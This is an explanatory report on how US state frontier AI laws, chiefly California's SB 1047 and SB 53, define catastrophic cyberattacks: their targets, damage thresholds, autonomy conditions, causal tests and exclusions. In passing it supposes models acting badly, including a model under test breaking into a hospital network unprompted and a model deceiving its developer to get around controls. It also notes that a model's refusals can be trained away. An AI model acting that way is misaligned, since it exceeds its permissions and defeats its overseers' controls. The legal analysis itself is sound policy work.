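# How US State Frontier AI Laws Define Catastrophic Cyberattacks

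## What a definition of catastrophic cyber harm does in these laws

Frontier AI laws are US state statutes that place duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common core as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a company that trains one is called a frontier developer.

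These laws deal only with disasters that a model could cause, and each defines which ones count. The definition lists acts and events, which lawyers call limbs, and sets a severity threshold based on the number of people killed or injured, or on the dollar damage. One limb covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers cyberattacks, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside crimes such as theft and extortion.

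California's first bill, in 2024, covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including those a person carried out using precise instructions from a model. The law now in force does not specify a target, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight.

### The bills and their outcomes

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53, which became the country's first frontier AI safety law in 2025. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), but the governor signed it only after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. The state made those changes through a chapter amendment, which New York uses to alter a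 law that has just been signed.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the first of these laws to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophe "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with these laws.

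| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| Early 2026 | New York's chapter amendment rewrites the RAISE Act |
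| 6 July 2026 | Governor J.B. Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315 |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended RAISE Act and SB 315 are due to take effect |

### Why the wording matters in a law that bans no hacking

Older statutes already make breaking into computers a crime, and the frontier AI laws add no new hacking offence. They place duties on the developer, who is usually not the attacker. These duties are mostly to plan, assess and report, and the definition of catastrophic cyber harm matters because they refer to it.

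California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier AI framework, meaning its written protocols for managing "catastrophic risk". The developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models. No frontier developer may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. If a kind of cyberattack falls outside the definition of that term, the company can leave it out of the framework, assessments and summaries without breaking the law, and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover statements about it.

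Incident reporting depends a little less on the definition. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and two of the four kinds listed in SB 53 refer to catastrophic risk. The other two are theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model. These count if they lead to death or bodily injury, even if the harm falls outside the definition of catastrophe.

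The definition matters more in SB 53 than it would in a law with detailed safety rules. An early California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for safety plans. Developers only have to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a deliberate choice, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The state therefore influences the content of a plan mainly through the definition, which determines which risks the plan has to discuss.

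The definition had more legal effect in SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text sent to the governor, barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The same term governed the safety protocol a company had to write before training began, the tests it had to run before release, and the warnings that employees could take to the state without fear of retaliation. Had the bill become law, a change to the cyberattack part of the definition could have decided whether a company was allowed to sell a model.

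The EU already has a reporting duty that depends on one definition. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

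### Harm that has happened and risk that lies ahead

SB 1047 defined a harm, while SB 53 defines a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster. The difference is smaller than the terms suggest, because SB 1047's duties also depended on whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It matters more whether a particular duty concerns harm that could happen or harm that already has.

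A forward-looking duty can apply before a model has harmed anyone. A developer assessing a model under SB 53, for example, has to consider whether a billion-dollar attack is foreseeable, so the dollar figure describes the scenario to plan for. In a backward-looking duty, such as reporting harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, the same figure is a threshold that, on the ordinary reading, the attack's actual damage must reach.

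Suppose a model under test gets into a hospital's network without being told to, and engineers cut it off after it has caused $200,000 of damage but no injuries. None of the laws would count this as a catastrophe, though it is good evidence that one is possible, and a careful developer would revise its risk assessment. SB 1047 probably would have required the developer to report the incident to the state within 72 hours, because that bill's reportable incidents included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 probably does not require a report, with one exception. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can trigger a report even without injury or damage, if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

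That outcome was deliberate. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly listed, among the amendments to SB 53, one that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". As a result, the state mainly loses information about near misses, which are far more common than disasters in cybersecurity.

### The parts of a cyber clause

A cyber clause has seven parts: the target, the act, the model's role, the causal link, the severity threshold, the rule for counting incidents, and the exclusions. A hypothetical case can show what each part does. A criminal gang uses an AI model to break into a clothing retailer's ordering system, and the retailer loses $700 million.

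An attack's target can determine whether a clause covers it. If the clause covers only critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water or hospitals whose failure would seriously damage security, the economy, public health or safety, it very likely doesn't cover the attack on the retailer. It would cover the same attack on a city's water supply. A clause that names no target covers both attacks.

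The act is the kind of conduct that counts. Suppose the model phones the retailer's finance department, imitates the chief executive's voice, and persuades staff to wire money, without ever entering the retailer's computers. Most people would call this fraud, but it is doubtful whether it is a cyberattack. A clause limited to cyberattacks may not cover it, but one that also lists theft by false pretense does.

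The state texts differ most on the model's role. If a gang member attacking a retailer reads the model's suggestions and types each command himself, the model has given hacking assistance, and a clause with an autonomy condition (a requirement that the model acted with little or no human oversight) does not cover the attack. If the gang instead gives the model the retailer's name and leaves it running for a week, the clause may well apply, although someone could still argue that choosing the victim is a form of human oversight.

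A definition's reach also depends on the causal link it requires between the model and the loss. If a model wrote only the deceptive email that got a gang into the victim's systems, and the gang did the rest with its own software, a clause limited to harm that a model "causes" would probably not cover the loss. A clause that covers harm to which a model "materially contributes" might, depending on how much the email mattered and how easily the gang could have written one as good.

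The attack's $700 million in losses exceeds a severity threshold of $500 million but falls short of one of $1 billion. The kind of loss can matter as much as the amount. If a clause counts only damage to property or loss of property, it is debatable whether weeks of missed sales count. Without them, the total might fall to the cost of repairing the systems.

A definition's counting rule determines which losses are added together. Suppose an AI model attacks forty retailers with the same method, causing $30 million in losses at each, or $1.2 billion in total. These losses would meet a billion-dollar threshold under a clause that adds up a series of attacks. If the clause requires the damage to come from a single incident, they would meet it only if the whole campaign counts as one incident, because each attack alone causes $30 million in losses.

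Exclusions apply last and remove cases that the rest of the definition would otherwise cover. For example, an exclusion for publicly available information removes a harm if the model only repeated a method that anyone could find on a public security blog, but not if the model discovered the flaw itself.

An attack has to satisfy every part of a definition, so it is hard to tell which definition is broader by comparing only one part. For example, if drafters drop the target requirement but add a strict autonomy condition, the new definition may cover fewer real attacks than the old one.

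### The legal material drafters had to hand

These parts had precedents. For the target, federal law has defined critical infrastructure since October 2001, when Congress included a definition in the USA PATRIOT Act. That definition, in *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)), covers physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. It lists no industries, although the findings in the same section mention telecommunications, energy, financial services, water and transportation.

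The federal test concerns the importance of the system, not the damage from a particular attack, so a brief and harmless intrusion at a major power company still counts as an intrusion into critical infrastructure. An AI bill meant to cover only disasters therefore also needs a severity threshold. The test is also national in scale, and a water system serving one mid-sized Californian city might fail it, so SB 1047 used its own definition, which referred to effects "in the state". Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), still defines critical infrastructure by reference to the 2001 text.

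State criminal codes already described the act of computer intrusion in detail. California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024) makes it an offence knowingly to access a computer system without permission, and a separate offence to help provide someone else with a means of access. It also has a category for computer systems necessary to public health and safety, and gives as examples drinking water and wastewater plants, hospitals, emergency services, telecommunication companies, and gas and electric utilities. This category is much more concrete than the federal definition. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 refers to it or defines "cyberattack", so a court interpreting the word might well turn to section 502.

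The monetary thresholds in state criminal codes are too low to identify a catastrophic cyberattack. In California, some penalties rise once a victim has spent more than $5,000 on checking its systems for damage. The New York State Senate's *Computer tampering in the first degree* sets a $50,000 threshold for the state's most serious tampering offence, a class C felony. SB 53's threshold is $1 billion, 20,000 times New York's. Criminal offences also depend on what a person knew or intended, a test that fits a hacker much better than it fits a model or the company that trained it.

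The third source, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), was an order on AI safety that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to give the federal government information about "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its three examples of such tasks was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target.

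That wording lacks several parts of a cyber clause. It has no damage figure, count of incidents or autonomy condition, and it is not limited to attacks on critical infrastructure, although the order used the federal definition of that term for other purposes. The word "enabling" is broad enough to cover a model that only helps a human attacker. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users reaching the dangerous abilities. The definition was this broad because the order focused on what a model could do, whether or not anyone was likely to use it that way. Companies had to hand over the results of their safety tests, including tests of how well a model found software flaws and built tools to exploit them.

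President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) confirms. The federal government has since returned to the capability approach. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process that identifies frontier models by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

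The states kept the 2023 order's computing threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and SB 1047, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure. For cyber risk, California's legislators replaced the order's capability test with a clause about attacks and the damage they do.

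## SB 1047 from its introduction to June 2024: $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) used the term "critical harm" only to refer to a list in its definition of "hazardous capability". The cyberattack item on that list covered at least $500 million of damage "through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", in a single incident or several related ones. The other items covered weapons that caused mass casualties, $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously did something the Penal Code forbids humans to do, and other threats of comparable severity.

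A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable one of these harms, and the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Covered models were those trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus others that performed about as well.

Only the crime provision required the model to act autonomously. Under the cyberattack provision, a person could pick the target, write the code and launch the attack, and the harm still counted if the model had made it much easier to cause. The model didn't have to supply "precise instructions", a requirement legislators added in August.

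The bill required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, including a cyber one, or come close to having one. If it couldn't, it had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol and test the model after training. It could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

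### The comparison test

To apply the "significantly more difficult" test, a developer had to compare the same attack with and without the model. Suppose a model can guide a group of amateurs through shutting down a regional power grid. Without it, they would need years of study or a hired specialist, so the capability counts. If the model can only write deceptive emails that the group could have written in an afternoon, that capability probably doesn't count, even if the resulting blackout costs billions.

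The bill didn't specify for whom the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. A foreign intelligence service may be able to black out a city without AI, while amateurs can't. Since the test was whether someone could use the model to enable the harm, it was probably enough that one plausible group of attackers would have significantly more difficulty without it, but a developer could have argued otherwise. The bill also didn't explain how much extra difficulty was "significant".

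The drafters defined the baseline more carefully. They compared an attacker who had a covered model with one who had none, so a developer couldn't defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a rival's covered model offered the same help. The attacker without a covered model was still assumed to have search engines, textbooks, existing hacking tools and smaller AI models. The text from the California Legislature shows that by 5 June Wiener had added large models that were exempt because they lacked hazardous capabilities to that list.

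### Critical infrastructure "in the state"

SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on physical or economic security, or on public health or safety, "in the state". The structure closely follows the federal definition of 2001, but the bill dropped the requirement of national importance and measured the effect in California.

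The words "in the state" describe where the effect would occur, so the system could be elsewhere. A transmission line in Oregon that supplies power to California could qualify, as could a data centre in Virginia that runs software for Californian hospitals. The cyberattack part of the definition didn't require the $500 million of damage to occur in California either.

As in the federal definition, whether a system counted as critical infrastructure depended on its importance, regardless of what a particular attack did to it. If a bank's payment network was important enough to qualify, thieves who drained $500 million through it without interrupting service would arguably still have attacked critical infrastructure. The bill did not define "damage", so it is unclear whether stolen money or lost business would count.

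### Where the $500 million came from

Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the threshold was $500 million. The figure was already in the February text, with no legislative finding to support it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 2 April, repeats the figure without giving a source. The sponsors' question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, describes the harms as extraordinary and says models did not yet have the capabilities to cause them, but it doesn't explain why extraordinary harm should start at $500 million.

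The closest thing to an account of the drafting is an August 2024 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours with Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. According to Calvin, Wiener first published an outline of his intentions, and the sponsors then helped him fill in the technical detail. The categories of harm and the computing threshold followed President Biden's 2023 executive order. Calvin also defended the $100 million training cost that Wiener added to the definition of a covered model in June, arguing that no state law could stop dangerous models from spreading if they were cheap to make. He gave no similar reason for the $500 million damage threshold.

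The $500 million figure can't have come from the executive order, which had no damage figure. Wiener's office or the sponsors most likely chose a round number that sounded catastrophic, but that is a guess. Calvin's account also doesn't quite explain why the bill specified critical infrastructure. He described the order's cyber category as very severe attacks on critical infrastructure, but the order's own example of a dangerous cyber capability covered many kinds of target.

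The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the bill but wanted to remove the $500 million figure. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, it called the threshold "remarkably high" and argued that developers would find it extremely hard to assess in early testing. It thought developers should deal with any model that can help attack critical infrastructure, whether or not the damage would verifiably pass $500 million. The institute also noted that the weapons limb counted only casualties, while the cyber and crime limbs counted only monetary damage.

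The testing argument is a good one. An experiment can show that a model finds and exploits a flaw in the software that controls a power station, but not what the attack would cost, which depends on how many stations use that software, how long the power stays off and how quickly engineers respond. A developer would have to estimate all of that, and one that wanted a low figure could probably choose assumptions that produced it.

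But dropping the $500 million threshold would have broadened the bill. Criminals regularly attack hospitals and utilities, and most of these attacks do far less damage than that. Without the threshold, a model that made any of them significantly easier would have had a hazardous capability, and the bill would have become a general law on AI-assisted hacking of infrastructure. The high threshold helped keep the bill narrow, which the sponsors had political reasons to want. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, defended the bill by stressing that it required tests only for an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks".

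The bill kept the $500 million threshold, but by 5 June it required the state to adjust the amount each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. At 3% inflation, the threshold would have risen to $515 million after one year.

### Objections to "hazardous capability"

The trade groups that opposed the bill objected more to a later sentence in the definition than to the dollar figure. Under that sentence, a capability counted even if it appeared only after "third-party experts" had modified the model to demonstrate it. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, wrote on 11 March that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The group predicted that this provision alone would halt the development of covered models.

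In a letter of 8 May, the Software and Information Industry Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and eight other groups also argued that the definition was overbroad, because it held a developer responsible for what others could do by in effect jailbreaking its model (SIIA, 2024). They asked how near a model had to be to a hazardous capability to count as too "close", and what a "reasonable margin for safety" was. They said liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

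The risk of cyberattacks was a strong reason to count modified models. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, but further training of the same kind can remove the refusals while leaving the skill intact. A test of only the finished product's behaviour would pass a model that could take down a power grid but normally refused to. In an example Calvin gave 80,000 Hours, Meta tests a future Llama model, finds that it can easily exploit unknown flaws in critical infrastructure, adds a safeguard and publishes the model for anyone to download. Someone then removes the safeguard for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Calvin thought this so foreseeable that Meta should bear some responsibility, but only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

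The opponents still had a point about the limits of foresight, and the Assembly's privacy committee later conceded part of it in its analysis of the bill. Under the committee's proposed amendments, the original developer stayed responsible for modified copies of a model until someone had retrained them with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for a model to be covered by the bill. Yet OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour starts to change after additional training on roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with a reported 13 trillion for the original training of GPT-4. The committee wrote that it wasn't clear a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of retraining. It proposed letting a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the limit from 2027.

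In response to the charge of speculative fiction, the Senate Judiciary Committee said that leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Those comparisons show that the industry took large risks seriously, but they are weak evidence about whether a model could soon cause $500 million of damage through a cyberattack. More relevantly, Wiener told the committee that safety tests suggested existing models had no hazardous capabilities but did show warning signs, and that developers couldn't rule out such capabilities in a larger model without testing it.

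The California Chamber also objected that a developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities before training but needed a trained model to test for them. The Senate committee answered that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule them out. It expected that most could not, and they could then go ahead with safeguards in place. In the spring, Wiener made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". By June, a developer could give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability instead of excluding the possibility of one. The Assembly's privacy committee still agreed that asking for this assessment before the model existed put developers in an impossible position, and it proposed abolishing the exemption.

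### The rewrite of June 2024

The Senate passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly's privacy committee proposed a new definition, along with many other amendments, for its hearing on 18 June.

| Part of the definition | 7 February | 5 June | Proposed on 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main term | Hazardous capability | Hazardous capability | Critical harm |
| Severity threshold for cyberattacks | $500 million | $500 million, adjusted for inflation | Mass casualties, or $500 million adjusted for inflation |
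| Counting rule for cyberattacks | One incident or several related ones | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Comparison test | Significantly more difficult without a covered model | Same, but the attacker may use exempt models | None |
| Autonomous crime | Any breach of the Penal Code | A breach with the necessary mental state that causes bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property | A serious or violent felony with the necessary mental state |
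| Publicly accessible information | No exclusion | No exclusion | Excluded |

The committee presented the change of term as a simplification, since the bill had been switching between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" for what was effectively one list. But it also meant that developers would decide whether there was an unreasonable risk that a model could cause or enable one of the listed harms, rather than whether the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The change removed the "close" wording, which the trade groups had found unclear, and the sentence about third-party experts. But the new definition still counted harms from modified copies, and developers still had to assess the risks of modification.

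The committee's version of SB 1047 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text had told them to "refrain" from releasing one. The committee consulted a dictionary and concluded that "refrain" arguably required developers only to try not to release such a model.

Adding mass casualties to the cyberattack provision filled an obvious gap. Under the February wording, a cyberattack that shut down hospital equipment and killed two hundred people, but cost only $50 million to repair, would not have met the provision's $500 million threshold. It could have counted only as a threat of "comparable severity". That phrase was so vague that *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the early text, paraphrased the whole definition loosely and added that clarification would be welcome. The new wording covered such deaths directly, although it did not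 specify how many counted as "mass". The weapons provision did not change, so half of the mismatch that the Future of Life Institute had noticed remained.

Related incidents still counted together, and the rule now applied to casualties as well as money, but the text didn't define "related". Attacks by a single gang using one flaw against 25 water utilities would surely count as related. It is much less certain that attacks by 25 separate gangs would count if each gang had got the same idea from the same model.

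The narrower crime provision also affected how the bill treated cyberattacks. Breaking into a computer without permission violates California's Penal Code, so the February text covered a model that autonomously hacked a chain of clothing shops and did $500 million of damage, even though clothing shops aren't critical infrastructure. The June proposal required a serious or violent felony, and California's lists of those felonies include murder, robbery and arson but not computer intrusion as such. The crime provision therefore no longer covered most autonomous hacking of ordinary businesses, which could now qualify only under the provision for other grave harms of comparable severity. The committee gave no specific reason for the change and may not have had hacking in mind.

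### From the comparison test to an exclusion for public information

The committee wanted to remove the "significantly more difficult" test because it saw the test as too broad an exemption. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not cover the robot, the committee wrote, because its creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife" and caused the same harm without AI.

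The same problem arises with software. Suppose a model running without supervision attacks a power company using methods that any competent criminal group already knows. The developer could argue that the model had no hazardous capability, because such a group could have done the same damage without it. Asking what people could have done without the model works reasonably well for advice, where the main worry is that a model gives people abilities they lacked, but it works badly when the model itself carries out the attack.

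Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore proposed to exclude harms resulting from information in a model's output if that information was "otherwise publicly accessible". The robot's stabbing would then count, because stabbing someone is not an output of information, and so would the unsupervised attack on the power company.

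The exclusion's effect on hacking assistance was more mixed. A model might read hundreds of public manuals and security notices and combine them into a workable plan for disabling a water plant. Under the old test the plan would count, because producing it without the model would take a great deal of skill and time. Under the exclusion, the answer depends on whether "the information" means the individual facts, which are all public, or the plan itself, which isn't. The sponsors had talked about information that was easy to find, but the exclusion also covered publicly accessible information that was hard to find, such as a method buried in an obscure forum.

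The committee called its solution "imperfect" and admitted two flaws. One was that it would effectively extend to advanced AI the protections of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. A site that hosts a user's hacking guide is generally not liable for what readers do with it. A developer whose model repeated the guide to an attacker would have a similar defence, even if the model had picked out that guide as the right one for the attack.

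The other flaw was that the exclusion covered information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it. If one company's model invented an attack on a railway's signalling system and a user posted it on a public forum, a second company could claim the exclusion when its own model repeated the method. The exclusion would cover more material as AI produced more of the internet's content. California later dealt with this in SB 53, which requires the public source to be something "other than a foundation model", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

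In June 2024 the committee left both flaws in place, and Wiener committed to keep working on the language. The committee approved the bill with amendments by 8 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's bill history, and the Assembly amended the text two days later.

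## SB 1047 as passed in August 2024: attacks by a model or with its precise instructions

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The enrolled bill, the final text that went to the governor, kept the $500 million figure from February, and its cyberattack provision still applied only to critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts had not specified the model's part in the attack, but the enrolled bill covered only attacks that a model carried out itself or gave "precise instructions" for.

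### The cyberattack limb, phrase by phrase

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four kinds of critical harm. A covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Cyberattacks are second on the list, after weapons.

The definition opens with the severity threshold, "mass casualties or at least five hundred million dollars" of damage. An attack that hurts nobody can therefore count if it does that much damage. The bill still doesn't define "mass casualties" or "damage".

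The harm must result from "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) gives the electric grid and the banking system as examples of what such an attack might shut down. Wiener addressed the letter, dated 11 August, to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had criticised the bill.

The attack must also happen "by a model conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," a cyberattack or a series of them. "Conducting" covers a model that runs the attack itself, and the definition doesn't require the model to act autonomously. A gang member could pick the target, watch every step and approve each command, and the model would still be conducting the attack. "Providing precise instructions" covers hacking assistance, in which a person carries out the attack using the model's instructions.

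The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech paraphrased this as a model that "conducts or instructs" attacks, which omits "precise", the word that most limits the second half of the bill's phrase. The bill doesn't define "precise". Presumably instructions are precise if someone could follow them without having to work out the important steps, but that leaves many cases unclear between a general lesson and a numbered list.

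Some kinds of help don't fit the phrase "precise instructions" easily. Suppose a model reads the software that controls a power station and reports a previously unknown flaw. The report would be valuable to an attacker, but it might not count as instructions for using the flaw. A deceptive email that gets attackers past a utility's staff isn't an instruction either. Computer code is harder to classify. A program is a set of instructions for a machine, while this part of the definition seems meant for a model advising a person. It would be odd if a step-by-step explanation counted and a finished attack program didn't, though a developer could argue for that reading. Under the February text, all of this help could have counted if the attack would have been significantly more difficult without the model.

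The limb mentions critical infrastructure again, as the target of the attack that the model conducts or gives instructions for. This leaves unclear how the definition applies when an attacker lies to the model. If a criminal describes a utility's network and says it is a training exercise, the developer could argue that the model gave instructions for an exercise, not for an attack on critical infrastructure. A court might well look at what the attack actually hit, because otherwise any attacker could take an attack outside the definition by lying.

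The rule for counting attacks together also changed, from "multiple related incidents" in the June proposal to a "series of cyberattacks" in the enrolled bill. It is still doubtful whether attacks by separate gangs would count together just because the gangs all got the same plan from the same model.

### The crime limb and the catch-all

The third limb covers crimes by a model and is the only one with an autonomy condition. The model must act "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law firm Pillsbury's summary of the bill also attaches that condition only to this limb. The severity threshold is the same as for cyberattacks. The model's conduct must also result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and it must be conduct that, if a human did it, would be a crime under the Penal Code requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting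 or aiding and abetting such a crime also counts, and New York's RAISE Act shares this wording.

This part of the definition again covers some of the hacking that the June proposal had excluded by counting only serious or violent felonies. The enrolled bill counts any Penal Code crime that requires one of the mental states it lists. That list doesn't include "knowingly", the word used in the state's computer crime law, but someone who knowingly breaks into a company's network nearly always intends to. So an unsupervised model that did $500 million of damage to a chain of clothing shops by hacking would probably have caused a critical harm under the enrolled bill.

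The cyberattack and crime limbs overlap, but neither covers an attack that a person directs against an ordinary business. The table shows how both limbs apply to an attack that causes $600 million of damage and no casualties.

| How the attack happens | Target is critical infrastructure | Target is an ordinary business |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts with limited human oversight | Cyberattack limb, and probably the crime limb | Probably the crime limb |
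| The model acts while a person approves each step | Cyberattack limb | Neither limb |
| A person follows the model's precise instructions | Cyberattack limb | Neither limb, unless the model's help counts as aiding and abetting |

The fourth limb might fill part of the gap. It covers "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the first three. A court would probably hesitate to apply it to an attack that narrowly fails the conditions of a specific limb, because those conditions would then have little effect. A retailer's lost money is also not obviously a harm to public safety. The fourth limb fits better when the drafters hadn't thought of the target. For example, a person might use a model's plan to disable thousands of home medical devices, which are perhaps too scattered to count as critical infrastructure.

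### What "materially enabled" adds

"Enabled" alone could cover very slight help, such as when a criminal uses a model to fix the grammar of a ransom note. "Materially" means the help has to matter, but the bill doesn't specify how much.

Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, considered someone who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he wrote that if that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model didn't help, ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs) wouldn't treat the developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker wouldn't have done the harm without it.

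These tests can give different answers for a capable attacker. Suppose a skilled gang could have planned a city blackout in six months, but a model helps it do so in a week. The developer could argue that the model wasn't a but-for cause, since the gang would have caused the blackout anyway, only later. But on an ordinary reading, saving the gang nearly six months is material help.

Either way, the bill again included a comparison with the world without the model, two months after the privacy committee proposed removing the "significantly more difficult" test. The comparison was now less of a loophole because it mattered mainly when a person carried out the attack with the model's help. Under the enrolled wording, the robot in the committee's stabbing example has caused the harm, so there is no need to ask whether it materially enabled the harm. The same is true of a model that attacks a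 power company on its own.

### The three exclusions

The exclusion for public information is the most important one for hacking assistance. The June version excluded harms caused by information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". In the enrolled version, the exclusion applies only if the information is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", and another covered model, or a modified copy of one, doesn't count as a public source.

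Calvin explained the "ordinary person" wording by saying that an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, put together to make and release a bioweapon, would count as a critical harm even though anyone could in principle read each paper. By the same reasoning, the exclusion would not cover a model that combines hundreds of public manuals into a plan for disabling a water plant, a case the June text had not settled.

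The wording about other sources partly addresses the committee's complaint about AI-written material, because a developer couldn't defend its model by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same answer. It could still point to a smaller model, since the wording rules out only covered models and their derivatives as sources. It is also unclear whether a public forum counts as another source when a user has posted a covered model's answer there.

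The second exclusion applies when someone uses a covered model together with other programs or AI models, and the covered model adds nothing material to the harm they could do without it. Suppose a gang builds a hacking tool and uses a covered model only to translate its menus. The tool would do the same damage without the model, so the exclusion applies. If the gang instead uses the model to choose which flaw the tool should exploit, the model has contributed materially. Developers had good reason to want this exclusion, because customers routinely build models into larger programs that the developers never see.

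The third exclusion removes harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. The opening of the definition concerns the model's role in the harm, while this exclusion concerns the developer's own activity. The difference matters mostly for modified copies. Suppose someone carries out an attack with a freely available covered model that they retrained on stolen records of past intrusions, but could have got the same result by retraining a small model that the bill doesn't cover. The modified copy enabled the attack, but the developer's release of the original made little difference. The list also includes storage, so a developer whose careless storage let thieves copy a model might have materially enabled what they did with it.

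### When the new words entered and who asked for them

The phrase "precise instructions" doesn't appear in the text that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed for its hearing on 18 June. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows it in the version of 22 August, whose definition of critical harm is identical to the enrolled one. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists versions of 20 June, 3 July and 19 August in between, so the phrase could have entered in July or August.

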